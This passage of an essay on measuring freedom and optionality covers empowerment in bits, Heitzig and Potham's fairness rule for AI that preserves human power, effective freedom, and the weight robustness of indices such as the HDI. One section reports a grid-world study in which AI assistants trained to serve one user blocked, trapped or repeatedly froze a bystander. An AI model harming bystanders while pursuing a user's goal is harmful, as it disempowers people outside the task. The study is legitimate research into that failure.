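A measure can also use the product without anyone noticing. Empowerment and similar measures of power are in bits, which are logarithms, so adding them amounts to multiplying the original numbers. In bits, the coast and the highlands have 2 and 0 under Plan A, and 1 and 1 under Plan B, so both plans total 2. Someone who added bits, thinking of them as just another unit for counting options, would have changed the verdict from Plan A to a tie.

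The result also depends on how the evaluator divides people into groups and on the size of each group. If she counts each person as having all of their group's options, and a share p of the population lives on the coast, Plan A averages 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p options per person and Plan B averages 2. Plan A scores higher when more than a third of the people live on the coast. But this assumes that people share in their group's power, and a coastal farmer with no influence over her government may have no more say than a highlander.

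### An assistant that serves one person

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an AI system increases one person's options and ignores everyone else's. The researchers simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal, and the assistant moves boxes that can block their way. The researchers trained the assistant either to raise the user's empowerment, estimated three steps ahead, or to help the user reach her goal. Neither kind of training took the bystander into account.

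The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random. Each row covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
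| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because the user's goal never required anyone to enter it. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when he came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that freezing was more common with goal-based training because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal, whereas the estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that he would move at random.

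The percentages are probably a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. The grids are tiny, the bystander never adapts, and the program that generates the layouts is designed to box in the user while keeping the bystander's path clear. The differences within a row are more informative because the layouts are fixed. Changing only what the assistant is trained to do raised the rate from 27% to 96%, so cramped surroundings alone don't explain the harm.

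As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached her goal significantly less often and the bystander more often. The researchers gave the two people equal weight and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize.

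Empowerment is measured in bits, and these can be summed across people. When each action leads to its own certain outcome, two people have a total of two bits whether one has four options and the other has one, or each has two. An assistant trained to maximize this total would be indifferent between the two distributions.

### A rule that protects people with few options

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want AI systems to favour equality more strongly. They score each person with the goal-based measure of power that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared with empowerment, and then combine the scores. If person h can reach kₕ goals with certainty, their rule ranks situations by

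Σₕ 1/kₕ^ξ

where a lower total is better. The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) is positive, and higher values give more protection to people with few options. They choose ξ = 1. If we treat the coast and the highlands as two people, Plan A scores 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 and Plan B scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so Plan B is better. In fact Plan B is better at every positive ξ, and the plans approach a tie as ξ falls towards 0.

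Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive the rule from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Some are familiar from social welfare theory, such as the requirements that it not matter which person has which amount of power, and that the score improve when someone gains and nobody loses. Others are less common, such as the requirement that adding an all-powerful person makes no difference. The most relevant axiom here is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one improves the score, as long as it does not reverse their order.

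Plan B results from Plan A by such a transfer, with one bit moving from the coast to the highlands. Anyone who accepts the axiom has therefore already ranked the plans, and the formula only reproduces that judgment. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this, saying that the right rule depends on what incentives we want an AI system to have and that their main worry is human disempowerment.

The value of ξ determines how strongly the rule protects someone's last real choice. Suppose three people have two options each, and one of them loses an option and so has no choice left. With ξ = 1, no gain to just one of the others can make up for this, but gains to both can. The total starts at 3/2 and becomes 1 + 2/k if the others each have k options, which is less than 3/2 when k is more than 4. Heitzig and Potham prove that if there are at most 2^ξ − 1 others, and each starts with two options, no gains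 to them can compensate for the loss. For this to hold with eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

Cote argues that an absolute view of rights, on which we may not infringe them whatever the consequences, can't be extended to uncertain situations without undermining the reasons for holding it. He defends a more moderate way of weighing liberty against welfare. The same problem may arise for the view that no gain to any number of people could justify taking away a person's last choice, because almost any long-term policy carries a small chance of doing that to somebody.

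A rule that strongly favours equality can also lead to great inequality. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI system that divides one unit of a resource between two people. If a person's power in bits is proportional to her share, an equal split is best. If it equals the square of her share, an equal split gives each person 0.25 bits, and the total is about 1.68 when ξ = 1. Giving everything to one person leaves her with 1 bit and the other with 0 bits, and the total is 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, which is better because the rule favours lower totals. So the rule favours concentrating resources when power grows fast enough with them, as it might with weapons or computing power.

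The approach was tested in a simulated grid where a locked door kept a person out of one part. In all five training runs, the system learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging, but the grid contained only one person, so the experiment didn't test the rule for combining different people's options.

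The result also depends on whether an evaluator combines scores across people first or over time first. Suppose the party in power has four options and the other party has one. In one country the two parties take turns governing, and in another the same party always governs. Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores at each moment and then add up the moments. If we apply their rule to the parties, leaving out discounting, the two countries tie, because at every moment each has one party with four options and one with a single option. They also describe an alternative that combines each person's scores over time first. When ξ is more than 1, this favours the country where the parties alternate. The tie is less serious in their full measure, which gives people credit now for goals they can reach later.

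Their preferred rule also gives later power less weight. In the grid experiment, each step counted 1% less than the one before. If a strategist applied the same discount to years, the options of people living a thousand years from now would have about 0.004% of the weight of ours. If she removed the discount, she would have to decide whether a generation of twenty billion people should count for more than a generation of eight billion.

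### People who may never exist

The number of people who will ever live depends on which plan a civilization follows. Each row of the table is a possible population in which everyone has the same number of options. The last column uses the logarithmic form of Heitzig and Potham's rule with ξ = 1, and higher scores are better.

| Population | Total options | Total bits | Average bits | Heitzig and Potham's rule |
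|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person with 17 options | 17 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 people with 16 options each | 160 | 40 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 100 people with 2 options each | 200 | 100 | 1 | −5.6 |
| 1,000 people with 1 option each | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | −10.0 |

Adding up options rewards population growth so strongly that the top-ranked world is one in which nobody has any choice. Adding up bits avoids this, because a person with only one option contributes nothing. But a hundred people with a single yes-or-no choice each still score higher than ten people with rich opportunities. The philosopher Derek Parfit found the same problem with adding up welfare and called it the repugnant conclusion. For any population of very happy people, some larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living has more total welfare.

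Averaging removes the reward for larger populations and ranks the solitary person with 17 options first. The score also falls whenever someone with slightly fewer options than average is born, even if she is glad to be alive and takes nothing from anyone. A plan could raise the average by discouraging births among the poor.

Heitzig and Potham's rule goes further against population growth, since each additional person adds a positive term to a total that is better when lower. If the population doubles while everyone's options stay the same, the score falls by one bit. An empty world has a total of 0, the best possible. The rule would also count someone's death as an improvement if the evaluator then removed him from the list of people, and as a loss if she kept him on it with no choices. Heitzig and Potham work with a fixed list, so these cases lie outside their model, and they expect population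 ethics to cause problems in very large contexts.

A strategist can avoid the problem for next year by counting only people who will exist whichever plan she chooses. This fails over longer periods, because who is born depends on who meets whom and when, and a major policy changes that for almost everybody within a few generations. After two centuries, probably no one would exist under both plans, so the measure would ignore the people whose options she wanted to protect.

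### Animals and digital minds

Heitzig and Potham's list includes only humans, which leaves out animals and digital minds. They note that deciding who counts as human may become difficult. Empowerment isn't restricted to humans, because its inventors meant it for any organism or robot that can sense and act.

An evaluator who counts the lives open to individuals must decide how much weight to give animals. A cow can't choose between a federation and a world state, but it has more options on open pasture than in a stall. Farmed animals outnumber people several times over, so if each had the same weight as a person, the treatment of livestock could easily decide whether the pastoral society or an industrial one scores higher. The evaluator could instead give each cow a hundredth of a person's weight, or none, but an engineer couldn't derive either number from the cow's sensors and muscles.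 Even leaving animals out by starting from a list of citizens is a judgment about their importance.

If computer programs can be conscious, a further problem is that their owners could copy them. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a program, each with two options. If the measure adds up everyone's options, the copies raise the civilization's score by two million. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule with ξ = 1, they add half a million to a total for which lower is better, so the score falls. If the measure takes the average, the score rises or falls depending on whether two options is more or less than the previous average.

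The number of choosers is also unclear. A million copies of a digital mind that run the same program on the same inputs will always make the same choice, which suggests counting them as one. If their inputs later differ, they may come to want different things, and the number of choosers could grow from one to a million without anyone starting a new program. If an evaluator left all such minds out until researchers knew whether they were conscious, a plan that gave them no options would look no worse than one that let them decide how to live.

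## Looking for verdicts that hold across many measures

A strategist who can't decide how much the options of digital minds should count may not have to. If Plan B scores higher than Plan A whether such minds count fully, a little or not at all, she can recommend Plan B and leave the question open. She could treat the other disputed judgments the same way. She would accept that each measure reflects somebody's values and rely on an *intersection ranking*, which places one opportunity set above another only when every measure in a chosen family does.

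### Effective freedom

Foster developed a version that he calls *effective freedom*. The family consists of preferences, each a complete ranking of the options, that the chooser might turn out to have. One set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference in the family. It offers more if its best option is also strictly better under at least one preference. The best option can differ between preferences, and the comparison doesn't require knowing how likely each preference is.

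Adding preferences to the family can reduce the number of pairs of sets that the ranking can compare. With one preference, it compares every pair by the best option in each. With all possible preferences, it ranks one set at least as high as another only if the first contains every option in the second. If the first set lacks one of those options, some possible preference puts that option first, and the first set loses on that preference.

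Between these extremes, the ranking can place one set of options above another even when the preferences disagree about every pair of options. Foster adds a fourth film, x, to the example of Kamala, whose moods alternate between dancing and fighting. In one mood she ranks the films w, x, y, z, and in the other she ranks them in the reverse order. In both moods she would rather choose from w and z than from x and y, because her favourite is always w or z.

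The verdict on Plans A and B depends on which views the strategist admits:

| Views in the family | Which plan offers more effective freedom |
|---|---|
| All put the dictatorship last and hold the federations equally good, but they rank federation, world state and pastoral society in every possible order | Plan B |
| The same views, plus one that puts F2 first | No verdict |
| All put a federation first, but they disagree about which | Plan A |
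| Every possible view | No verdict |

In the first row, the best that Plan A can offer anyone is a federation. Plan B offers an equally good one, and it also offers the world state and the pastoral society to people who prefer them. The verdict for Plan B no longer holds if even one person prefers F2 for its tax system, so the strategist can recommend Plan B only if she has already decided that nobody's view about tax should count. She no longer has to choose a single measure, but choosing the family of measures requires the same sort of judgment.

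Effective freedom also assumes that people will know their preferences before they choose from the set. For people who must choose earlier, Sen proposed a stricter test. One set ranks at least as high as another only if it contains a single option that every preference in the family ranks at least as high as everything in the other set. Suppose some people rank the world state (W) first, F1 second and the pastoral society (P) last, and others rank them in reverse. A plan with W and P offers more effective freedom than a plan with F1 alone, because it includes everyone's favourite. Sen's test does not rank the two plans, since neither W nor P is better than F1 for both groups. Withholding a ranking is reasonable here, because a civilization that committed early to W or P might end up with the future it likes least.

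### Ranking the remaining pairs

If the preferences in the family disagree about which of two sets is better, the strategist can add a rule that completes the ranking. Foster suggests counting the options that each set effectively contains, which are its own options plus any other option that is no better than the set's best under any preference in the family. This count never contradicts the intersection ranking. With one preference, it ranks sets by their best option, and with all possible preferences it is just the number of options in the set.

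For the family in the first row of the table, Plan B effectively contains all six futures. F1 can stand in for F2 and F3, and everything in the plan beats the dictatorship. Plan A effectively contains only its own four. If the strategist then admits one newcomer who puts F2 first, Plan A still scores 4, but Plan B's score depends on the rest of the newcomer's ranking:

| Newcomer's ranking, best first | Plan A | Plan B |
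|---|---|---|
| F2, F1, F3, W, P, D | 4 | 5 |
| F2, F3, F1, W, P, D | 4 | 4 |
| F2, F3, D, F1, W, P | 4 | 3 |

One person's opinion about futures that she likes less than F2 can therefore reverse the result. Like the simple count, this count also changes when somebody divides a future into variants. Adding ten more people with the newcomer's ranking would make no difference, because the rule depends only on which preferences are in the family, not on how many people hold them.

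Majority voting among measures lacks this protection. Suppose the federations have a similarity of 0.4 and the strategist consults three measures. The simple count favours Plan A. Maximum diversity favours Plan B, and so does the expected value of the best option if she believes that the dictatorship is always worst and the federations are equally good. Plan B wins by 2 to 1. Adding counts with ceilings of 4 and 5, which both favour Plan A, makes Plan A win by 3 to 2. Adding diversity with equal shares at order 2 and at infinite order, which both favour Plan B, makes Plan B win by 4 to 3. The winner changes each time even though the plans stay the same and someone could defend each added measure.

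Averaging has the same weakness. The simple count and the diversity measures can share a scale because both express choice as a number of wholly different futures. The average of the simple count and maximum diversity is 3.33 for Plan A and 3 for Plan B. If the strategist adds the two extra diversity measures, Plan A's average falls to 2.85 and Plan B's stays at 3, which reverses the ranking.

People usually average measurements because they expect the errors to cancel out, as when several thermometers measure the temperature of one room. That reason doesn't apply here if Cote is right that people who measure freedom differently disagree about what freedom is. Averaging rival conceptions of choice doesn't give a better estimate of anything. The average could still be a fair compromise between the people who hold them, but that would depend on how many people hold each conception, not on how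 many formulas there are.

The strategist could try splitting one vote among near-identical measures. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) describes the equivalent fix for the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme publishes to compare countries. For many years the HDI was the plain average of three scores, for health, education and income. Entering education twice and giving all four scores a weight of 1/4 would probably change some countries' ranks. Splitting education's original weight of 1/3 between the two copies would leave every rank the same.

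This works because everyone can see that the two education scores are copies. Copies are harder to identify among measures of optionality. Weitzman's measure and maximum diversity both discount similar futures, but at a similarity of 0.4 they rank the plans differently. Deciding whether to give them one vote or two is much like deciding whether two similar federations are one option or two.

### How often rankings survive a change of weights

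Critics have long complained that the weights in country indices are arbitrary, so these indices offer some evidence about how much agreement to expect across measures. Using HDI data for 2004, Foster and colleagues checked whether any set of weights, including one that puts all the weight on a single component, would reverse the ranking of any two of 177 countries. For 10,875 of the 15,576 pairs (69.8%), no weights could reverse the ranking because one country scored at least as high as the other on every component.

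The figure is much lower for countries with similar totals. Among the ten countries with the highest scores, only 4 of the 45 pairs kept the same order under every set of weights. Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and was ahead on all three components, so its lead held whatever the weights. Ireland led Canada by the same margin but was behind on health, and moving 5 percentage points of weight to health from each of the other two components would have put Canada ahead.

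Other indices did worse:

| Index | Number of components | Pairs that no weights can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| HDI, 1998 | 3 | 73.2% |
| HDI, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 2 | 47.4% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 6 | 4.2% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 10 | 1.5% |
| Index of Economic Freedom, 2008 | 10 | 6.5% |

The three rows for the Environmental Performance Index use the same data, grouped into fewer or more components. The share of safe pairs depends on how often the components disagree. The number of components matters less than it appears to, since adding exact copies of a component would change nothing. With two components, the share of safe pairs is (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau, the proportion of pairs that the two components rank the same way minus the proportion that they rank in opposite ways. If the components are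 unrelated, τ is 0 and half the pairs are safe. With three unrelated components a quarter would be safe, and with ten only 1 in 512. The HDI has a high share of safe pairs because countries with good health also tend to have good schools and high incomes.

A high rate of agreement can mean that a family of measures contains little variety. If a strategist tested Plan A against Plan B with twenty versions of the simple count, she would get a unanimous verdict but learn nothing about diversity. The national figures probably also overstate how often measures would agree about plans, because many of the 15,576 pairs compare a rich country with a very poor one, and those pairs are easy to rank without an index. Strategists are more likely to need a measure for plans that are hard to tell apart, like the countries in the top ten.

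A less demanding test considers only weights fairly close to the ones the index started with. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in a later paper also called *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, score each comparison by

r = lead / (lead + largest reverse lead)

The lead is the winner's margin at the original weights. The largest reverse lead is the loser's biggest possible margin at any weights, or 0 if it can never be ahead. A pair with score r keeps its ranking as long as the original weights make up at least 1 − r of the mixture, whatever the rest of the mixture is. Australia's lead over Sweden scores 100%, and Ireland's over Canada scores about 14%. For 2004, about 92% of all pairs scored at least 25%, compared with 20 of the 45 pairs in the top ten.

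The method also applies to opportunity sets. Each possible preference replaces a component, the value of a set's best option replaces a country's score, and probabilities replace the weights. Requiring a ranking to hold for all probabilities gives effective freedom, and using a single set of probabilities gives Arrow's measure. The score r applies to the cases between these two.

Beliefs about preferences can take the place of components too. If all orderings of the six futures are equally likely, Plan A scores 5.6 and Plan B 5.25. Under the belief that the dictatorship is worst and the federations are equally good, Plan A scores 4 and Plan B 6, once we double the scores to match the scales. With equal weight on the two beliefs, Plan B leads by 0.825, and Plan A could lead by at most 0.35 under any weights, so r is 0.70. Without the doubling, r would be 0.48, so the choice of scale changes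 how secure the verdict looks. Foster and colleagues note that only comparisons that hold under every set of weights are unaffected by such rescaling.

A theorem in the 2012 paper suggests that the strategist can't avoid choosing a family by judging each pair of plans herself and leaving the hard pairs unranked. The theorem concerns alternatives that have scores on several components. Suppose her ranking is transitive, respects any advantage on all components at once, has no sudden jumps, and doesn't change when she mixes both alternatives with a third in the same proportions. Then there is a set of weightings such that she ranks one alternative at least as high as another exactly when every weighting in the set does. Judgments that meet these conditions therefore already imply a family, even if she has never written it down.

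Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, show how narrowing the family of measures produces more verdicts. They assume that people have agreed on the smallest and largest weight each component may have, and they test whether a country's improvement over time holds under all the weights within those limits. The plain-average version of the HDI rose in 111 of 123 countries between 1980 and 1985. In 62 countries no component fell, so the index would not have fallen under any weights. Limiting the weights for health and education to between 10% and 70%, and the weight for income to between 5% and 90%, raised the number of robust improvements to 78. From 1980 to 2013, all 123 countries improved, and the same limits raised the number of robust improvements from 103 to 110.

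These results need some caution because in an earlier version of the same work, *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* (2016), Seth and McGillivray reported that more than two-thirds of the improvements between 1980 and 2013 were not robust to the weights they selected.

Fewer verdicts hold across a wider family of measures. Seth and McGillivray cite a 2008 study in which Cherchye and colleagues varied the HDI's weights together with the way it rescales and combines its components. Nearly 75% of the country comparisons for 2002 could then be reversed. A measure of optionality has at least as many disputed parts, since the evaluator also has to choose the components.

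### Who chooses the family

Seth and McGillivray assume a consensus about the limits on weights, but they don't say how people would reach one. The history of the HDI suggests that this could be difficult. In 1991 the economist Allen Kelley argued that income deserved more weight because it gives people the capacity to choose among many other goods. Twenty years later the economist Martin Ravallion observed that the three weights were still equal. He had hoped that public debate would change them, and found it "hard to believe that the HDI got it right first go".

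People who use Sen's idea of capabilities have faced a similar choice. Sen has refused to endorse one fixed list of the capabilities that matter. He thinks the right list depends on its purpose and should come from public discussion, not from theorists working in advance. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has published a list of ten, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that without a list, a theory of justice can't distinguish freedoms that deserve protection from those that need limits, such as businesses' freedom to pollute. She treats the list as open to revision and hopes people with very different religious and moral views can endorse it.

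The disagreement between Nussbaum and Sen matters for intersection rankings because these rankings require a family of measures. Nussbaum's approach supplies measures immediately, and people who disagree can propose changes. Sen's approach gives the measures more legitimacy, but it may not produce them in time for a strategist who needs an answer this year.

Anna Alexandrova's work on measures of well-being could help with either approach. Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, holds that these measures can contain value judgments and still be objective in an important sense. She thinks researchers should state the value judgments in their measures, check whether they are controversial, and consult the people whom the research concerns. A strategist who followed this advice would report that Plan B keeps more options open and add that her verdict ignores all preferences between tax systems.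 The citizens of the federations could then object.

Disclosure works less well over centuries, because most of the people who would live in these futures can't take part in the debate. People alive today can try to speak for them, but may misjudge what their descendants will care about.

Whoever decides which views are admissible also has considerable power over the result, because each admitted view can block a verdict. A government that wants Plan B can exclude views that favor F2 as unreasonable, and one that wants to prevent any change can admit a few extreme views to block the verdicts. Publishing the list of admitted views makes such tactics easier to notice, but they can still work, particularly if the same government appoints the reviewers.

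Participants can also misreport their views. Someone who thinks the federations are equally good but prefers Plan A for other reasons only has to claim that F2 is her favourite to stop Plan B from ranking above Plan A. The drafters of Plan B could respond by keeping F2 open in name, for example with a referendum clause whose conditions are unlikely to be met. Plan B would then offer more effective freedom than Plan A again, even for a family that includes her stated view, because the ranking treats every future as either open or closed. Grading futures by how easily people can reach them would show that F2 is barely open, but the participants would then have to agree on the grades.

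Unranked pairs can also lead a committee to give up an option for nothing. Suppose a committee starts with a draft that keeps open everything in Plan A and also the world state. Its family consists of the views under which Plan B won and the one that puts F2 first. The family gives no verdict between the draft and Plan B, so the committee feels free to switch to Plan B. There is no verdict between Plan B and Plan A either, so it later switches to Plan A. It has now lost the world state and, according to every view in the family, gained nothing. The committee can avoid this by recording the drafts it has given up and refusing any plan that offers less effective freedom than one of them.

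Arrow's demand for a complete ranking seems too strong for a strategist with time to think, who can respond to the lack of a verdict by looking for a better plan. The demand is more persuasive when a treaty is about to expire or a rival is about to act, because delay can then be worse than choosing a bad measure. If the existing arrangement continues whenever the measures disagree, its supporters need only one admissible measure that favors it to block a change.

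A committee could reduce this advantage by agreeing in advance on a rule for deadlocks. One candidate scores each plan by its worst result under any view in the family. Used alone, this rule can overlook clear improvements. Foster and colleagues give the example of two alternatives that score (2, 3, 3) and (2, 4, 4). The rule ranks them equally because each has a worst score of 2, although the second is higher on the other two scores. The committee can avoid this mistake by first discarding every plan that loses to another on the intersection ranking, then applying the worst-case rule to the rest.
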